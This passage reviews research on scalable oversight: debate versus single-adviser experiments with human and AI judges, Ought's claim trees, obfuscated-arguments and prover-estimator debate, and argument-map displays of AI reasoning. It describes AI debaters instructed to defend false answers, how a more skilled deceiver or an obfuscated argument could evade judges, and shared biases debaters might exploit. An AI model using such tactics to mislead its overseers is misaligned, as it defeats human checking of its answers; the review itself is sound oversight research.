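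The first experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish's team found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. The next year, Julian Michael's team had people debate in writing about a passage, and the judge could see only the excerpts they revealed. *Arguing for the Truth* reports that judges were significantly more accurate with these debates than with a single adviser. Akbir Khan's team also found that debate helped when AI debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Zachary Kenton's team used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When those judges had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judges answer directly. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the earlier gains came from debaters passing on facts from the hidden text, which doesn't require the judge to be better at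 weighing arguments.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose judges from 650 candidates based on their beliefs about COVID-19. They picked 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles.

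The AI systems argued for three rounds and could cite relevant sources, and the judge could question them. Judges took part in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The table shows how often they were right before and after each session.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All judges, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All judges, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
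| Mainstream judges, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical judges, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges' accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points with debate and fell by 1.3 with consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues say that mainstream judges benefited most, by 15.2 points, but that figure is the gap between those judges' final scores with debate and with consultancy. Debate improved both mainstream and sceptical judges' accuracy by about 7 points. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate. This difference is uncertain, because a test of whether debate's advantage depended on judges' beliefs was not statistically significant.

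When judges started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, they ended with the right answer only 49% of the time. The figure was 40% for mainstream judges and 61% for sceptics. Perhaps people who trust scientific consensus are easier to sway with citations of journal articles, but the study didn't test this.

The judges' general beliefs also had little effect on their starting answers. Sceptics started out only about three points less accurate than mainstream judges, probably because someone can be sure that masks work without knowing how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether debate can help people whose general beliefs lead them to the wrong answer.

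Judges' confidence in particular answers is better evidence about confirmation bias. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges had given with low confidence, 50% of those given with moderate confidence and 33% of those given with high confidence. Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, corrected 42% of the high-confidence wrong answers, though the difference could be due to chance. Debate's clearer advantage was that fewer judges abandoned right answers. Among highly confident judges who started out right, 13% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 27% after consultancy.

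The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges of claims about climate change. It reports that debate's advantage over consultancy ranged from 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate change. The overall advantage on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the advantage on climate change was presumably closer to 4.

### Facts that few people know

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, each of whom saw one debate or questioned one consultant. The researchers chose topics on which a wrong general belief tends to produce wrong answers. For example, a judge might first say whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, and then choose whether the US government in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or paid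 for research into them and gave up. People who think such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the second answer, which is false.

About half the judges in each experiment started with the right general belief. Where the split was too uneven, the researchers dropped some people at random from the larger group. This let them measure changes in both directions, because a group that is nearly all right at the start has little room to improve. Because of this balancing, the final scores don't show how accurate the public would be, since the public may not be evenly split.

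In the main debate experiment, 92 people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which took three short turns. The readers' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. If debate had no effect, a change this large would occur by chance less than 3% of the time (p = .028). Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group's initial answers were less accurate than random guessing, which makes its improvement harder to interpret. If the debate had confused everyone into choosing at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. However, the number of people who changed their answers, calculated here from the published percentages, suggests that the improvement wasn't only due to random guessing.

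| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 | 41 |
| Right at first, then switched | 4 (11%) | 18 (44%) |
| Wrong at first | 54 | 39 |
| Wrong at first, then switched | 19 (35%) | 16 (41%) |

With a single consultant, people abandoned right answers about as readily as wrong ones, which makes sense because the side the consultant took had nothing to do with the truth. After a debate, people who had been wrong were more than three times as likely to switch as people who had been right. Talking to a consultant raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a hundred-point scale without making them more accurate, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

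The comparison between the two groups is weaker than it looks. They started ten points apart, and their final scores differed by only nine points, which chance could easily produce in groups this small. People in two of the other experiments also read a debate and answered again before a group discussion. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6% after reading a debate. This ten-point gain is smaller than the headline figure but probably closer to the truth, and the final accuracy is clearly better than guessing.

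Debate also failed to correct many mistaken judges. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among judges who started with the wrong general belief, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Among judges who started with the right general belief, it rose from 62% to 70%.

The false side may also have been unusually easy to catch. To stop the debaters from converging on the same position in different words, Carro and colleagues told each one to keep its case consistent with a general position. In the supersonic debate, the false side therefore had to argue that no aircraft could reliably fly that fast, and its opponent could mention Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976. A more skilled deceiver would have admitted that Concorde existed and lied only about American policy. The instruction may have made debate look more effective than it would be against such a deceiver.

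Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. After the debate about US policy, for example, a judge might have to say whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges were right 50.6% of the time on the first question before the debate and 58.4% of the time on the second question after it. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because the final score was close to that in the main experiment. However, 58.4% wasn't significantly better than guessing. The true difference between the two experiments' final scores could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the benefit may have carried over completely or not at all.

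### Adding up three judges

An overseer could also ask several people to judge the same debate and take a vote. Carro and colleagues tested this with answers they had already collected, sorting people who had read a debate on the same question into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028), the highest final accuracy in any of the human experiments. After the debate, weighting produced the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority did (47 instead of 45).

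Votes improved more than individual judges did, partly because of simple arithmetic. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

The vote's accuracy is higher than *p* if the judges are usually right and lower if they are usually wrong. With the combined accuracy of the 324 judges as *p*, the vote's accuracy is 48% before the debate and 63% afterwards. The vote gains 15 points while individuals gain 10, just because the average judge went from slightly worse than guessing to clearly better.

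Voting is therefore a poor way to correct a mistake that most of the judges share. In the weighted vote after the debate, groups were right 86% of the time when most members had started with the right general belief, and 44% of the time when most had started with the wrong one. A hospital that wants a useful vote on a sepsis alarm should include people who disagree about alarms in general.

The people in these voting groups did not talk to each other. In a separate experiment, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it in small online groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. If a committee behaves the same way, it loses no accuracy by voting before it talks and may avoid some unjustified confidence.

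Confidence right after the debate was more informative. Across the main debate experiment and the discussion groups, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. A director could accept the confident answers and send the rest to an expert, but about a quarter of those she accepted would still be wrong.

### Advisers who are usually right

When most people ask an AI system a question, it gives its best answer, which is usually right, instead of taking the wrong side half the time. An overseer of such a system has a stronger reason to accept its answer than a judge had in any of the debates above.

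Recchia and colleagues' first experiment was closer to this situation. Participants questioned a model that was usually right, and some first read its arguments for both answers, in effect a single-turn debate. Those participants scored 73% and the rest scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Copying the model's direct answers would have given a score of 75%, and only the group that scored 69% did clearly worse than that.

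Reading the opposing arguments made people defer less to the model. On average, talking with the model multiplied the odds participants gave its answer by about three if they had read both arguments, and by about five if they hadn't. This probably explains why those who had read both did better when the model was wrong. That finding comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, so another experiment needs to confirm it.

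The researchers also looked at 72 conversations in which the participant ended up right although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. A better model would contradict itself less often, including when it was wrong, so this method may stop working as models improve.

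The freelancers in the second experiment saw the model's answer but no argument against it, and the list of AI-written questions didn't help them. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues point out that these results provide little evidence about stronger methods, such as debates with several turns.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study by Samuel Bowman's team, in which people talking with a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. On factual questions, participants took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in the others. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. The shorter conversations could also have been about easier questions, so the reanalysis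 doesn't establish how people succeeded.

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested AI analyses with no opposing debater. They recruited 162 people who reported medical training or experience and gave them questions from the US medical licensing exam. Participants answered, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

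That is a bigger gain than Rahman and colleagues found with debate, but it doesn't show that an opponent is unnecessary. The AI was right in 65% of cases, so people could improve by following it more often, even if they couldn't tell its good analyses from its bad ones. They would have done better by copying it every time. The main problem was under-reliance. When the AI was right, participants who had started out wrong switched to the right answer only 36% of the time.

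When the AI's analysis was wrong and the participant had started out right, the participant switched to a wrong answer 10% of the time. In the COVID-19 study, judges in that position ended up wrong 51% of the time. The participants with medical training may have been harder to mislead, but the difference is probably also because the COVID-19 adviser had instructions to defend the false answer and three rounds to do it.

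A rough calculation shows how much depends on the adviser's record. Combining Rahman and colleagues' results for consultancy, judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. If an adviser is right in a share *q* of cases, and judges react to it in the same way, their accuracy will be

*q* × 84% + (1 − *q*) × 37%

| How often the adviser is right | Judges' accuracy |
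|---|---|
| 50% | 61% |
| 65% | 68% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 79% |

The judges are equally gullible in every row, but they score higher than the 70.1% that people reached with debate once the adviser is right more than about 70% of the time. Debate could therefore seem useless compared with a good adviser but essential compared with one that was wrong half the time.

The kinds of error would still differ. With one adviser that is right 75% of the time, judges would accept 63% of its wrong answers and reject 16% of its right ones. If judges of a debate were right 70% of the time, whichever answer the AI system favoured, they would accept 30% of its wrong answers and reject 30% of its right ones. Debate would then lower accuracy by about two points and cut over-reliance by about half, which is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. However, judges would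 probably accept more than 30% of the wrong answers, because a capable AI system may be most likely to go wrong on questions where the false answer sounds convincing.

### What an opponent adds

Debate could help judges because they see a case for both answers, or because each debater can reply to the other. Elasky and colleagues tried to separate these two effects, using AI systems to judge solutions to programming and logic problems. One AI system proposed and defended a solution, and in some versions another assessed it and could agree or disagree. Removing the later replies made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

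Adding a critic helped in only three of the five combinations of models tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Judges then endorsed fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Carro and colleagues also had mixed results when they showed their debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did.

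If people resemble the AI judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, an overseer could get most of the benefit of a long exchange from one good objection. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment is consistent with this, since its opposing arguments didn't reply to each other. Rahman and colleagues' transcripts also suggest that opponents matter because of what they bring up. Two language models checked the transcripts for persuasion techniques and found that conflicting evidence came up in about 67% of debates and 43% to 56% of consultancies.

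None of these experiments gave the judges a map. The debates were in ordinary prose, without links from objections to the claims they attacked or labels on the cruxes. The results support showing people the case against an answer, which a paragraph can do as well as a diagram. They also suggest that when an AI system maps its own rationale, a rival system should write the objections.

The experiments described here compared having an opponent with having none. They didn't test whether arranging those objections in a map helps, for example whether the medical director would be more likely to notice the missing first-hour patients in a box on a map than in a sentence from the opponent. Researchers could test this by giving some judges the transcript of a debate and others a map with the same content.

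## Claims checked one step at a time

Judges in AI debates usually read the whole exchange. Nobody could do that with an argument of several thousand steps, but a crowd might be able to check it if each person took one step and somebody combined their verdicts. For this, the argument has to form a tree, in which the main claim rests on a few subclaims, each of those may rest on others, and every branch ends in something a person can check quickly, such as a quotation. Most checkers wouldn't need to know the main claim.

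### Ought's film reviews

In 2020 Ought, a nonprofit research lab, tested this idea on film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. Either way, the expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that counted against each step. This is one of the trees for a false claim, reworded and without its quotations:

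- The reviewer is glad that the film's political statement has spread around the world, although China banned the film.
  - Subclaim: the reviewer stresses the film's political view of Chinese history.
  - Subclaim: the reviewer stresses the film's criticism of Chinese communism.
  - Subclaim: the reviewer describes a politically charged reception.
  - Subclaim: the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

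One participant might see a single subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimate how likely it was to be true. Another might see the main claim and the subclaims, and estimate how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. No participant saw the rest of the tree. At least four people judged each step, and Ought counted the main claim as true only if every step passed.

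The analysis covers 49 trees with 207 steps. For comparison, other participants judged the claims with no evidence, or with quotations but no subclaims. Ought collected a total of 2,722 judgments.

| | Claim alone | With quotations | With subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

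With the full trees, over-reliance was only 4%, but under-reliance was 58%. These results are also optimistic, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each column. In the last column, a step failed if its most sceptical judge (roughly speaking) rated it below 23%. Under a more ordinary rule, which passed a step if about three quarters of its judges rated it above 50%, accuracy was 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

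Ought also found no clear difference between the trees with subclaims and those without. The experiment therefore suggests that quotations help people judge a claim, but gives little evidence that splitting the claim helps further.

### Where the judges went wrong

Under the more ordinary rule, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. (These counts imply an accuracy of 57%, so Ought seems to have classified one tree differently in its two analyses.) For eight of the nine false claims, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. In the tree about the Chinese film, for example, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics, and none of the subclaims shows otherwise. The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and missing evidence can't be quoted.

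Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations included the phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the clues, such as one character's college degree, were too scattered through the review to fit into a short quotation.

Some true claims were rejected for a similar reason. One reviewer showed approval of a film by describing at length how a decent woman puts up with petty hostility until she snaps, but no single sentence of the review conveyed much about the film's quality. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and built the trees also contributed to eight of the 12 wrongly rejected claims.

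Ought suggested letting the second expert explain objections in words, which seems the most useful change for anyone designing an argument map. It also suggested larger trees with simpler steps. Those steps might be easier to judge, but having more of them would give the judges more chances to make a mistake.

### How errors add up

Suppose an argument has ten steps, and a judge assesses any one step correctly 95% of the time. If all ten steps are sound, the argument passes only if the judge gets every step right, which happens about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Three independent judges deciding each step by majority vote would be right on a given step about 99.3% of the time (3 × 0.95² − 2 × 0.95³), and on all ten about 93% of the time.

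False claims are less likely to get the wrong verdict. If one of the ten steps is flawed, the claim passes only if the judge misses the flaw and accepts the other nine steps.

| | One judge per step | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| True claim rejected | 40% | 7% |
| False claim accepted | 3% | 0.7% |
| Judgments needed | 10 | 30 |

This helps explain why Ought's strictest rule rejected so many true claims and accepted hardly any false ones. A procedure that rejects a claim if any one step fails is cautious by design. It also needs very good judges. If each judge is right only 70% of the time, a true ten-step claim passes 3% of the time with one judge per step and 9% with three. More steps also make a true claim less likely to pass. Even with three judges per step who are each right 95% of the time, a true 100-step claim passes only 48% of the time.

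An overseer working alone faces the same trade-off when questioning an AI system. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate how many checks the overseer should make. In one of their examples, a false claim survives a properly done check 20% of the time. The overseer does the first check properly 98.5% of the time and each later one slightly less often. If she wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, she can make anywhere from 2 to 11 checks. With one check, she accepts too many false claims, and with 12 she can no longer be sure of accepting enough true ones.

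Zhang and colleagues also show that checking a claim in parts can beat checking it all at once, but only if the parts are sufficiently easier to check. They have no data from people, so it's unclear how often real arguments meet that condition.

### Errors that judges share

The gain from voting depends on judges making different mistakes. Suppose each judge is still right about 95% of the time, but on 3% of steps they all make the same mistake, perhaps because they read an ironic quotation literally. With three judges per step, a true ten-step claim then passes about 73% of the time instead of 93%. Adding more judges can't raise that above 74%.

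Ought's results suggest that shared mistakes are common, since judges of different trees kept overlooking missing evidence. Carro and colleagues found a similar problem when they used copies of one AI model as judges and gave most of a panel the same false belief. Majority voting did not correct the mistake, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

Debaters might also exploit biases that people share. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage in debates with known right answers. If such a strategy misled the average judge more often than not, voting among judges would make it more effective.

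### Flaws that nobody can find

When there are too many steps to check them all, checkers also need a way to decide which ones to check. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious obstacle to this, which they found in debates between people and called the obfuscated-arguments problem. An argument can have so many parts that nobody can find the flawed one, even when both debaters know that the conclusion is false.

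*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. If you multiply two enormous prime numbers, a quick test can show that the product isn't prime, but finding the two factors may be practically impossible. Suppose a dishonest debater says the product is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows at least one of these ten claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor.

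An overseer can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. Random checks don't help much either. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is flawed, checking 20 steps at random will find the flaw 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, every step the overseer checks will be correct, as it would be in an honest argument.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and more points for larger errors.

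The prover can't gain much from a flaw that it can't find itself. Suppose it has hidden one false subclaim among ten but can't identify which one is false. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is only 10 points too low, so it gains little. If it hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the estimator's error shrinks to about one point.

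The proof that this works has some demanding conditions:

- An honest prover must be able to answer correctly every subclaim that its argument uses.
- The argument must be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion.
- Each claim must have only a few subclaims, because the limit that the proof sets on the estimator's computing work grows more than eightfold with each extra one.

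Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with a drug that two thirds of studies support. A sixth of all the studies could be badly flawed without overturning the majority. But a single wrong step can make a mathematical proof fail, so they suggest having computers check proofs.

If a true claim has no stable argument, this procedure rejects it, so it helps prevent over-reliance but causes some under-reliance. The guarantee is that AI systems trained with these rewards would learn to answer nearly all questions correctly, but a judge could still side with the wrong system in a particular debate. Three later co-authors found and fixed a mistake in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main proof. Nobody knows yet how many of the arguments that matter in practice are stable.

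### How much a judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate a judge needs to read. In its procedure, one debater writes out an entire computation, the other claims one step is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a problem with a million bits of input, the judge needs to read about 20 bits. For a problem a thousand times larger, the judge would need to read only about ten more. Most of these bits identify the disputed step, and checking it takes three.

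This is encouraging about how much human time debate might require, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Such debaters would always find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, so obfuscation wouldn't be a problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much the judge would have to read if debaters had realistic limits, or if the debate needed human judgments about values.

Both theoretical results also assume that the judge's answers are correct. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to relax that assumption in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post for the UK's AI Security Institute. The debater attacking a claim could overrule a small share of the human answers, say 1%. The claim would then win only if its argument still held no matter which 1% of those answers were wrong.

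The 1% depends on which questions are counted. People might misjudge only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win might steer them towards those questions. To rule this out, a hospital would have to test its staff on the questions that trained debaters ask, rather than on ordinary ones, and it may not know the right answers.

### People checking AI solutions

Recent experiments have tested a milder kind of splitting, in which one person checks all the steps. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues asked American undergraduates to check AI-generated solutions to school maths problems. They randomly assigned the students to different displays and analysed the results of 125. Some students read ordinary text, while others saw one step at a time, with a summary of the problem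 beside it and matching colours for the important numbers.

| | Ordinary text | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% |
| Faulty steps identified | 66.1% | 79.3% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 |

Students given either of two other structured displays, one of them a graph, also did better than those given ordinary text. The differences in time could be due to chance.

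The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did. The share of faulty steps identified is better evidence, since students couldn't score well on it just by assuming a solution was wrong. But the article reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, faulty steps and time. Three identical results are very unlikely, so at least two of them are probably copying mistakes.

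With only one correct solution per student, the experiment also provides little evidence about under-reliance. A better mix would be closer to the one in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), where people judge individual facts that an AI system extracted from science news, and about 30% of the facts are wrong.

Simpler help, such as highlighting key facts, can also save time. *HoT* (2025) reports that highlights helped people check AI answers nearly 25% faster, in about 47 seconds each. The time saved is useful only if people remain as accurate, and *HoT* cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate. Splitting text into smaller claims doesn't reliably help fact-checking software either. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the effect varies with the length of the text and the strength of the checker.

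The students in Zhou and colleagues' study could see the original problem throughout and go back to earlier steps. The results therefore support showing one reader an argument in steps, but we can't infer from them what happens when each reader sees only one step.

### What a single step leaves out

Suppose a tree for the sepsis alarm includes the subclaim that the alarm catches 60% of cases, with a quotation from the Michigan study. One judge reads the quotation and accepts the subclaim. Another accepts that an alarm that catches 60% of cases is worth buying. Neither misjudged what they were shown, but the study's 60% leaves out many patients who fell ill in their first hour, and the second judge was thinking of all patients. Someone who saw both steps and the study might notice that "cases" means something different in each step.

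Barnes and Christiano encountered a related problem, in which a debater's claims were all true but misleading together. They addressed it by letting the opponent challenge whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer. That helps, but whoever judges the challenge needs to see more than one step.

Value questions suffer even more from being split up. Splitting a numerical estimate can work because a formula recombines the parts, but there is often no agreed formula for weighing harms against benefits. A false alarm that takes five minutes of a nurse's time seems trivial by itself. At Michigan's rate of 163 false alarms per 1,000 patients, these alarms would take nearly 14 hours for every 1,000 patients. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the nurses would otherwise be doing and how many patients the alarm saves. A judge who sees only the five minutes can't weigh those things.

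Voting on each step can also produce a decision that most of the voters oppose. Suppose three committee members would each buy the alarm only if it catches enough cases and its false alarms are tolerable.

| | Catches enough cases? | False alarms tolerable? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Finance manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

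Both steps pass by two votes to one, so if the hospital decides step by step, it buys the alarm even though two of the three members are against it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The hospital can't resolve the disagreement by checking facts alone, because what counts as "enough" and "tolerable" depends partly on the members' values. The doctor and the nurse form the majority on one step, and the doctor and the manager form it on the other, so combining the two results gives a verdict that only the doctor shares.

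The error calculation doesn't apply to such steps either, because it assumes that each step has a right answer for the majority to find. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value from their theory. Carro and colleagues also avoided subjective questions, because a change in people's opinions wouldn't show that their judgment had improved.

The hospital's medical director could still ask others to check the factual steps, such as whether a quotation supports the catch rate. But to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting, she needs to see the catch rate, the false alarms and the demands on staff together.

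## AI reasoning shown as a graph or as text

A medical director who needs to consider an alarm's catch rate, false alarms and demands on staff together could use a diagram or prose. Wang and colleagues compared the two formats using their Graphionale software.

They first showed a rough version to ten people at their institution. Some complained that reading boxes full of sentences felt like reading the text again, and that large diagrams were tiring to drag around the screen. One wanted three or four layers, with three to five boxes in each. The final version limits the number of boxes and shows much less text in each.

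### Building and shortening the map

Graphionale gives a language model, GPT-5.4, a question and an answer. The model writes out the reasoning as a map, with one claim in each box and no more boxes than the argument needs. It then shortens each claim to a subject, a relation and an object, or to a label of at most six words. For example, a sentence about shapes that cycle through medium, small and large becomes "left size: M-S-L cycle". Readers can hover over a box to see the full sentence, and open or close branches.

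Suppose a puzzle says that Anna got up at 6 am, gardened until 8, and was at her office from 9 am to 5 pm, when the park closed. When could she have gone to the park? The right answer is between 8 and 9 am. A map for a wrong answer might look like this (the example is invented):

- Anna went to the park between 5 and 6 pm.
  - Support: she left the office at 5 pm.
  - Objection: she could have gone before work.
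    - Objection: she was gardening from 6 to 8 am and at the office from 9 am.

The last box is true, but it doesn't rule out the hour between 8 and 9. The map also leaves out the park's closing time.

The researchers made flawed maps like this by picking a wrong answer at random and having the model argue for it. Two people then checked 180 maps, 60 of which argued for wrong answers. Of those 60, half drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence, 43% contained a false statement, and 17% left out something important. A model's own mistakes might be harder to spot, since a wrong answer the model reaches by itself is probably more plausible than one chosen at random.

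### Fifteen puzzles each

Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 204 people to four groups. Two groups solved verbal puzzles, such as working out a timetable or the order of seven objects, one with maps (57 people) and the other with prose (50). The other two groups worked out which shapes completed a visual pattern, one with maps (51) and the other with prose (46). Participants learned the format from a short tutorial, whereas the Princeton students had practiced for a semester.

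Each person got five easy puzzles and ten hard ones. They answered each puzzle before seeing the AI system's answer and reasoning, unlike judges who already know what the AI system thinks. They could then change their answer. The AI system was wrong on one easy puzzle and four hard ones.

The table shows how people with maps differed from people with prose, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Figures marked "about" were calculated for this report from the published ones.

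| | All verbal puzzles | Hard verbal puzzles | All visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | −14* | −20* | about +11 |
| Under-reliance | about +3 | about +4 | +19* |
| Wrong AI answers replaced with the right one | +13* | +18* | −23* |
| Appropriate trust (right AI answers accepted or wrong ones rejected) | about +3 | +6 | −17* |

On verbal puzzles, people with maps accepted fewer wrong answers and usually found the right one instead. On visual puzzles, people with maps did worse on every measure, though the rise in over-reliance could be due to chance.

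Wang and colleagues may overstate their finding when they report that the benefit on verbal puzzles appeared only on the hard ones. Each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong AI answer, so the easy results are very noisy, and judging by the published averages, over-reliance fell by about 9 points there too. Only four hard verbal puzzles had wrong AI answers, apparently the same four for everyone. The analysis allowed for differences between people but not between puzzles, so four other flawed maps could have given a noticeably different result.

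### When the AI system is usually right

Over-reliance fell by 20 points, but appropriate trust on hard verbal puzzles rose by only 6, which wasn't statistically significant (p = .064). One reason is that people could over-rely only when the AI's answer was wrong, which happened on four puzzles in ten. They also seem to have rejected slightly more of the right answers.

Whether the map helps overall therefore depends on how often the AI system is wrong. If it were wrong on 10% of hard questions instead of 40%, the map would prevent about two mistakes per hundred questions and cause three or four. The two effects would cancel out at an error rate of about one in six. This is a rough estimate, because the 4-point rise in under-reliance could easily be due to chance.

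The researchers also asked people how much they enjoyed thinking hard, with statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun." On verbal puzzles, over-reliance fell by about 20 points among people who scored above the middle, while the others showed no reliable difference.

But across both kinds of puzzle, people who enjoyed thinking also rejected more right answers with the map. For each additional standard deviation of enjoyment, the map reduced over-reliance by roughly another 14 points and increased under-reliance by another 7. Since the AI answer was right twice as often as it was wrong, the two effects roughly cancel out in the total number of mistakes. The map seems to have made these people more suspicious in general, rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

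### The format that people liked

For both kinds of puzzle, people gave higher ratings to the format that served them worse, so a company choosing a format by user ratings would have picked the wrong one. On verbal puzzles, people with maps were less satisfied than people with prose (by 0.76 points on a seven-point scale), found the reasoning harder to use and felt they had learned less. On visual puzzles, people with maps were more satisfied (by 0.74 points) and found the reasoning more engaging and more helpful. Each person saw only one format, so nobody compared the two directly.

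The verbal ratings may be low because people noticed the AI system's mistakes. About 23% of those who used maps on verbal puzzles linked their confidence in the design to whether the AI system's reasoning was right, compared with 6% on visual puzzles. One person wrote that they stopped trusting the AI system to answer correctly after finding a mistake. This reaction is reasonable and would lower ratings while improving decisions. The explanation fits the visual puzzles less well, because people with maps rejected more right answers there and yet were more satisfied.

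### Why the map failed on shapes

Wang and colleagues think a diagram helps when its form matches the form of the problem. In a verbal puzzle, each box can hold one step of the reasoning, and the links show which steps depend on which. In a visual puzzle, people have to compare shapes, and a map of statements about those shapes makes them translate between words and pictures. Consistent with this, many participants asked for highlighting on the pictures themselves, and the undergraduates who checked AI solutions to maths problems did better with a graph than with ordinary text.

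The account explains why a map might be useless for visual puzzles, but not why it was worse than prose. Prose also describes shapes in words, and 27% of the people who read it asked for highlighting too. The map's shortened labels are a likely cause of the difference. A label like "Left size: M-S-L cycle" is harder to check against a picture than a full sentence, and people had to hover to see the sentence. They spent 28 seconds on each visual puzzle with the map and 37 with prose, so they may often not have hovered.

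With the map, people rejected many more right answers, which suggests that they understood the reasoning less well, even if they felt they understood it better. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the map made flawed reasoning look more credible than it was, but in that case people should have accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

The flawed maps also had different kinds of errors. On verbal puzzles, the error was typically a wrong conclusion drawn from sound evidence, while on visual puzzles it was more often a false statement about the picture. A map draws attention to the links between claims, so it may help people find a faulty inference but not a false claim. This could explain some of the difference in over-reliance, but not why people rejected more correct answers on visual puzzles.

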